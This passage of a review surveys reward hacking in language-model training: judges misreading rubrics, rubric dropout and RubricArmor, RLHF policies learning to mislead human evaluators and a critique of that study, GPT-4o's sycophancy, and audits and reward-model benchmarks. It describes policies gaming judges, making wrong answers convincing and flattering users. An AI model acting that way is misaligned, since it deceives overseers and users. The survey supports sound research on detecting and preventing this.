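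### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, ran the most thorough test of rubric rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. During training, responses were scored by either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses with the same rubrics. Any difference between the training judge's reward and the panel's therefore comes from how the judges apply the criteria.

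Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but not 25 steps earlier. They then measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This measure focuses on what the policy has just learned and leaves out mistakes the judge was already making about the original model.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
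|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the credit the policy gained in each interval was unearned. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together, but the panel still unanimously rejected about a fifth of the new credits. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because a credit was cleared if even one panel member accepted it.

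Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. In the medical setting with the weak judge, unearned credits rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with both 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but so large a difference between the judges is probably real.

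A developer could easily have missed this difference when choosing a judge. On a separate set of responses graded by medical experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The frontier models scored about the same as the strong judge. This four-point gap on fixed responses grew very large once training rewarded a policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

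### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose each of 53,447 unearned credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. Almost all fell into three types, which the table illustrates with the invented pay-rise rubric.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It covers achievements but not comparable salaries |
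| The judge treats something unstated as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | It says to stay calm, and the judge infers a plan for a refusal |
| The judge accepts something that is only related | 29.4% | It mentions inflation, and the judge counts this as comparable salaries |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have relied more and more on the same few weaknesses rather than finding new ones, which makes some of them easier to fix. In about a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response that met only one, so writing a separate criterion for each requirement should help.

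### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalisation gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubric. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric present and with only the prompt:

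gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these responses more likely. A gap closer to zero means the policy now tends to write the same kind of response without the criteria as it would with them. When the gap stops closing, the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the reward is still rising.

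In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint. Using the gap to decide when to stop had a modest benefit in these runs. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest.

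The measure works because the policy can already satisfy a rubric it is given. The panel gave the original model 0.75 on the medical prompts when the rubric was in its instructions, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it. But the gap only measures the policy against the rubric, so it cannot show whether the rubric describes good advice.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

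Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared it, at the end of training, with the model it started from. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The three models also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training with the strong judge |
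|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight is on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% is on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that a fault is absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier for rubric writers than listing all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or misleading.

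A policy can therefore gain reward by adding material. In this run, responses became 2.8 times as long. The share of criteria they satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Longer responses made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A response earns reward for a true statement that matches a criterion and usually loses none for a false one beside it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether rubrics with more weight on faults would prevent the decline.

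The judges without the rubric were not neutral either, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. Some of their preference for the original model follows from those instructions. The standard is sensible for medical advice, but all the judges were language models, and clinicians might have weighed completeness differently.

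A better judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science it fell about a fifth as much. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges did not see the rubric.

### Preferences that no criterion mentions

A judge can also have tastes of its own, such as a liking for certain words. These are hard to study in an ordinary run because many operate at once and nobody knows the true reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to a judge. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second looked for a chosen feature. The reward was

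reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

One study tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on instruction following and on medical questions, which made eight runs. In six runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

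The step at which exploitation began varied widely. In one medical run, it began as early as step 68. On instruction following, it began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the set format and step 478 for self-praise. It tended to begin sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. A developer who tested the judge that favored self-praise for 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong.

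Rewarding self-praise harmed medical answers more than the other biases did. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias, but only 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise. When the judge rewarded particular words or blessings, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so those biases removed most of the gain from training but left the model above its starting score. The added bonus was large and perfectly consistent, so these runs probably show faster and clearer exploitation than a real judge's milder preferences would cause.

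### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to vary the rewarded criteria from step to step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rubric Dropout* that many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the answer contains.

They first measured the decline in ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses on benchmarks outside the training data. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training response. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science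 benchmark, the stronger judge's score had dropped about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A method called Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

On average, this only scales a response's advantage down, and GRPO then undoes the scaling. What changes is how consistently training rewards each kind of improvement. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points of weighted score, one because of a single criterion with weight 4 and the other because of four criteria with weight 1. If training drops each criterion independently with probability f, the variance of a response's lead is

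f(1 − f) × sum of (weight × lead on that criterion)²

With f = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the first response and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the second. Both leads average 2, but the first is either 4 or 0, while the second usually stays near 2. Training should therefore reinforce tricks that satisfy one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

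The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical benchmark | Science benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout left the best score during training about the same on the medical benchmark and raised it only slightly on science, so its benefit came mainly from slowing the later decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical prompts did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The results for smaller policies were less regular, and each figure comes from one run.

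Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria cover the same thing and each is dropped half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at every model size. Neither version needs extra calls to the judge, so dropout is easy to add to a run, but it cannot penalise a fault the rubric does not cover.

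### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find those missing criteria in advance. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. This response gets full marks under a rubric whose only criterion is the correct capital.

Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker model then tries to write a bad response that satisfies every criterion. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Each revised criterion must check a single requirement, which should also reduce the partial credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found so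 often.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics straight from the language model. The attacker needs to write an actual response. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%. The repairs made the rubrics only slightly longer, raising the average from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark.

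Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best method. The strongest policy's win rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next-best method.

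The evidence on reward hacking is indirect. RubricArmor led on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which suggests that its gains do not come from padding. But the reported scores are for finished policies, so they do not show whether quality would fall in a longer run. The attacker's search, like REFORM's search for reward-model errors, is far shorter than a long training run. If the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, that mistake can become part of the rubric.

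### Judging work that experts find hard

Every method that relies on a judge assumes that the judge can recognise good work, which is doubtful for some of the tasks developers would most like to train on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% for revised judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig, Joren and Benton then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

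The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. Still, the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that strength on other tasks does not guarantee good judgment of research.

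Baig and colleagues found some evidence of a systematic mistake in how models judge research proposals. When two proposals address the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. A judge that is right 60% of the time could still train a policy slowly if its mistakes were random, but a policy trained against a judge with this bias could learn to echo the question closely without proposing better research.

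A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The commenter estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might well improve both sets of judgments, but in a long reinforcement learning run the judge would have to make that effort for millions of responses.

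## The case for human supervision

A judge model can apply written criteria to millions of responses, but developers still have to find out whether its scores are right. Afrin and Shihab showed for ensembles, and Moya and colleagues for automatic checks, that this requires information from outside the scores. For an arithmetic problem, that information is the known answer. For an essay or a piece of advice, supporters of human supervision think only people can provide it.

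Rubrics and judges still depend on people. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that these evaluators can score many responses without a new human judgment each time, but their standards come from preferences, annotations or criteria that people supplied. Human judgment is not the only source of feedback. An experiment, for instance, can show whether a research proposal was good, but usually long after the training run needed a reward.

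### Four jobs for people

People can write demonstrations, compare responses, write criteria, or audit samples of what the policy produces during training. They catch different errors in each of these jobs, and the amount of work each job takes grows differently as a run gets longer.

The first two jobs were central to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked responses for 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

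Demonstrations give the policy good answers to imitate, which helps when it does not yet produce the kind of answer people want. They also give it no score to exploit. The developer pays for them once, before reinforcement learning begins, so a longer run does not add to their cost. DeepSeek used human-annotated examples in this way for tasks without a reliable reward. But demonstrations written before a run cannot correct a reward model that turns out to overrate "pls" at step 2,000. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT models trained on demonstrations and then comparisons to those trained on demonstrations alone.

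A human comparison can correct a reward model that misranks two responses, if labellers see responses of that kind. Most InstructGPT comparisons involved responses written before reinforcement learning, so they contained little information about what the policy wrote later. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset.

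Each time the developer refits the reward model, it spends more on comparisons. Just adding comparisons to the first batch is poor value, because the achievable gain grows very slowly with their number.

Written rubrics can catch a fault that a labeller might miss in a quick comparison, such as an invented statistic. Their cost depends mainly on the number of different prompts, since one rubric works for every response to its prompt. A second pass through the same prompts needs no new rubrics unless the policy learns to do something the old ones don't cover.

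An audit can catch an exploit that nobody anticipated, because the auditor reads the policy's current responses and can object to anything in them. Auditing time grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the time per step is small. If auditors read 100 responses every 500 steps in a run as long as R1-Zero's, they would read 2,000 of its 5.3 million responses. At 15 minutes each, that would take 500 hours.

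### How often labellers agree

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as the people who had compared Reddit summaries two years earlier. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better of two responses with probability q. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If labellers are equally accurate and make independent errors, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 93% of the time and a majority of five about 97%, so a developer could get fairly reliable labels by paying several people to label each item.

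The calculation fails if labellers make the same mistakes, because they then agree while being wrong. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labellers did.

In another test, they split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So a reward model can predict a new labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller could, at least on responses like those in its training data.

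Experts disagree too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers by five language models to 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct 84.1% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. For two of the models, only about 15% of the answers were correct, and two people who each marked 85% of answers wrong at random would agree on 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

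kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians' average kappa was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a larger part of the study, earlier ratings had left 2,770 answers unresolved, and one more physician's rating on each settled 2,537 of them, so getting extra opinions did help.

The quality of an answer depends on more than whether it is correct. The medical benchmark HealthBench includes physicians' judgments of whether a response meets clinical standards. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75% in the benchmark's own tests. Agreement between a language model and the physicians covered the same range, so a physician is not clearly a more consistent judge of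 fixed responses like these than a good model. Judging research is probably even harder, as the disagreements among the safety researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues suggest.

### Preferences that labellers share

A preference that labellers share can do more damage than disagreement among them, because a policy can learn to satisfy it. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early summarisation project at OpenAI that used 60,000 human labels. The company had asked labellers only to make sure that the summaries were accurate, and they preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original text, so the models learned to copy. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would only have taught the models to copy more reliably.

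For its next summarisation project, OpenAI supervised its contractors more closely. It paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they evaluated, gave them frequent feedback, held individual video calls and monitored how often they agreed with its researchers. The contractors still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. But length accounted for only part of the improvement. The contractors preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after a correction for length.

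The instructions also affect what people reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two responses differently at each stage.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The central objection to human supervision is that a policy can learn to exploit people, not just reward models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers so that they could tell when people were wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size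 wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated their evaluators, who had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program in a pilot study. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

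After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether a response came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
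| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there means its mistakes had become more convincing. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the questions. The readers did only a little better than that before the models were trained, and in one case they did worse afterwards.

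The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and ran slightly more tests on them, so carelessness does not explain the results. These programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them hard to read. The students therefore relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. On the questions, the trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

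### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The training code also cut each passage given to the policy to 482 tokens, which left about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When they repeated the training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

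They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they tried the new set-up with the shortened passages, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but it cannot fully explain the reward hacking, which disappeared with the other changes even when the passages were shortened.

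This check covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students, but they did not rerun the experiment without it.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique on the forum LessWrong, where a version of it appeared as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They defended the shortened inputs as common in popular training software, and the missing passage as a fair imitation of people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is reasonable for hurried labellers, but a developer can usually give a reward model the relevant document, and their paper did not mention that the reward model lacked it.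 The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of human checking can fail badly against a policy trained to sound right. Because of these problems with the setup, it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces such a policy.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Unlike hired labellers, users have no instructions and often judge advice about their own lives. One prominent failure involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

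OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour responses that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

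The problem got through several checks before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Late on 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

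OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The episode does show that human supervision can fail in one role while working in another. Users' quick reactions favoured the update, while experts who had spent longer with the model were uneasy about it. Their unease was too vague to turn into a reward, but OpenAI could have stopped the release because of it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such judgments, even when its measurements look good.

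### Giving evaluators AI assistance

One way to address these failures is to help people check responses. OpenAI proposed this in 2020 for questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to verify. A second model can write a critique that lists possible errors, generate tests for a program, break a task into smaller parts, or argue against the response in a debate. In the passage experiment, a second model might have pointed out that a quotation did not appear in the text. A reader could confirm that with a quick search, but might not have noticed it unaided in three minutes.

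Studies have reported that critiques help people find bugs in code and that debates lead them to more truthful answers. According to Wen and colleagues, however, most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most after long training. They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model.

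The critic may also be fooled. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a policy trained against a language-model judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. Those answers could also fool judges from other model families, so choosing a critic from a different developer may not solve the problem. A person must also still read every response, so assistance makes each label better or quicker but doesn't make it possible to label millions.

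### Choosing what experts should label

When expert time is scarce, developers can use *active learning* to choose which responses experts label. They score a large pool of responses with an ensemble of reward models, send experts the responses whose scores vary most across the models, and refit the models on the new labels. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that this did no better than labelling a random sample. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to its actual errors.

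A likely explanation is that reward models agree about responses they all overrate, so the experts never see those responses. The pairs that do cause disagreement may be close calls that experts would also disagree on. A random sample includes the shared errors in proportion to how often they occur. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's overall quality, unlike a sample chosen for disagreement.

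The result comes from one study of older reward models, and other ways of choosing which responses experts review may work better. Shen and colleagues found the worst reward hacking among the highest-scoring responses, which suggests sending some of those to experts along with the random sample. The experts would then see cases where the reward models agreed but were wrong.

### Audits outside the training loop

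Yang, Fu and colleagues would use people more sparingly. They propose periodic expert audits and other independent evidence, such as occasional automatic checks and frozen judges from an unrelated model family. The results should stay outside the training loop so that they can be used to detect when the reward rises without a matching improvement in the policy. People would set the objectives, look for drift and intervene when the automatic signals become unreliable.

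Keeping audit results out of the reward matters because a policy can only learn to exploit what affects its training. If auditors' verdicts become rewards, the policy may learn to write whatever auditors tend to approve of. Restarting a run until it passes the audit creates a weaker version of the same problem. But an audit that doesn't feed into training can only prompt someone to stop the run or repair the reward. Moya and colleagues did use audits to correct the training updates, but they checked a quarter of all accepted answers. Checking a quarter of R1-Zero's responses would mean reviewing about 1.3 million.

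The survey cites indirect evidence that an independent check helps. In a system called SPELL, a judge that learns only from its own majority verdicts can drift until it labels every answer correct. Checking the judge's updates against questions with known answers limited this drift. No comparable experiment has yet shown that occasional human audits can limit drift in a judge that grades essays or advice.

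How much an audit can find depends on how well the auditors read. Suppose a fraction p of the policy's responses contain some new exploit, and an auditor who reads one of them recognises it with probability s. If these chances are independent, an audit of n responses finds at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 3% of responses contain the exploit and auditors read 100 responses, they have a 95% chance of finding it, provided they recognise it every time they see it. The chance falls to 78% if they recognise it half the time, and to 14% if they recognise it one time in twenty. Reading more responses can make up for inattention, but it doesn't help if no auditor can recognise the exploit.

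An audit covers few responses, so people can spend more time on each one. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers had three minutes to judge an answer, but groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers used to mark those judgments. Spending an hour on each of 2,000 responses would take one person roughly a year.

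## Whether a failing reward can be noticed in time

Auditors who spend an hour on each response help only if they find a fault before the policy has gone far past its peak. Much of the disagreement about learned rewards is about whether anyone can catch faults that early. If a developer can tell when quality peaks, even a fragile reward model is usable, because the developer can stop the run there. Otherwise the developer has to keep runs short, as DeepSeek does, or restrain the policy so tightly that it improves less than it could.

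### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The obvious way to test a reward model before training is to count how often it scores the better of two responses higher. In a made-up example, a reward model ranks 95% of 2,000 test pairs correctly, and most of its 100 errors are on pairs of nearly equal quality. But one response in a thousand ends with a flattering line, and the reward model gives every such response the highest score even though the line makes it worse. About four of the 2,000 pairs include one of these responses, so the flaw causes only about four of the 100 errors. Fixing the other 96 would raise accuracy to 99.8% but leave this flaw in place.

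A run that samples 512 responses per step produces a flattering response about once every two steps. Each one gets the highest score in its group, so training makes flattering responses more common. Once they make up half of the policy's output, half of all random pairs contain one flattering and one ordinary response, and the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong. Its accuracy on the policy's current responses is then about 48%, while its accuracy on the original test pairs is still 95%. A reward model with 90% accuracy could be much safer if all its errors were on pairs of nearly equal quality.

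### How well benchmarks predict training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Some prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best reward model tested scored 84.1%.

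Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well, but they predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could train a policy badly if the two came from different lines of language models. The benchmark's responses come from 20 existing models and from people, so they cannot include what a policy will write after long training against the reward model.

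Other studies find weaker relationships. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold model. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of personal preferences, the best of which had a rank correlation of 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, most reward models now score above 90 on the original RewardBench. At that level, a reward model's vulnerability to hacking matters more than another point of accuracy.

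Accuracy predicts improvement poorly partly because it counts every error equally. Shang and colleagues show that some errors do no harm. If a bad response's score is wrong but still below the policy's current average, training usually makes the response less likely anyway. Other errors can even help when a policy writes a mediocre response far more often than the best one. Training on an accurate reward can then first make the policy favor the mediocre response and keep it stuck there for a long time, which a reward model that underrates that response avoids. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors in which all the worse responses score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

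They also prove that errors on very rare responses hardly affect training, but the proof requires those responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. The flattering line in the example could therefore ruin a long run even if it did no harm in a short one.

Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts may help. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of judges' verdicts on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained against them, while a score that also took the quality of the judges' reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range limits what the first correlation can show, but the result suggests that a judge can be right for reasons that fail once a policy is trained against it.

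### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. A reward model that scores four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 may rank them correctly, but it provides only a weak training signal to favor the best one.

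The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, should offset some of this effect while also amplifying small errors.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. One of the models used for training ranked every pair as the gold model did, but its scores were deliberately compressed.

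| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, so a developer should test accuracy on responses from the policy that will be trained.

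These results mostly concern the early part of a run. Razin and colleagues found that with enough training against an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Rapid early improvement is therefore not evidence that a reward model will keep working later in the run. They also found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

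### Predicting which errors a policy will find

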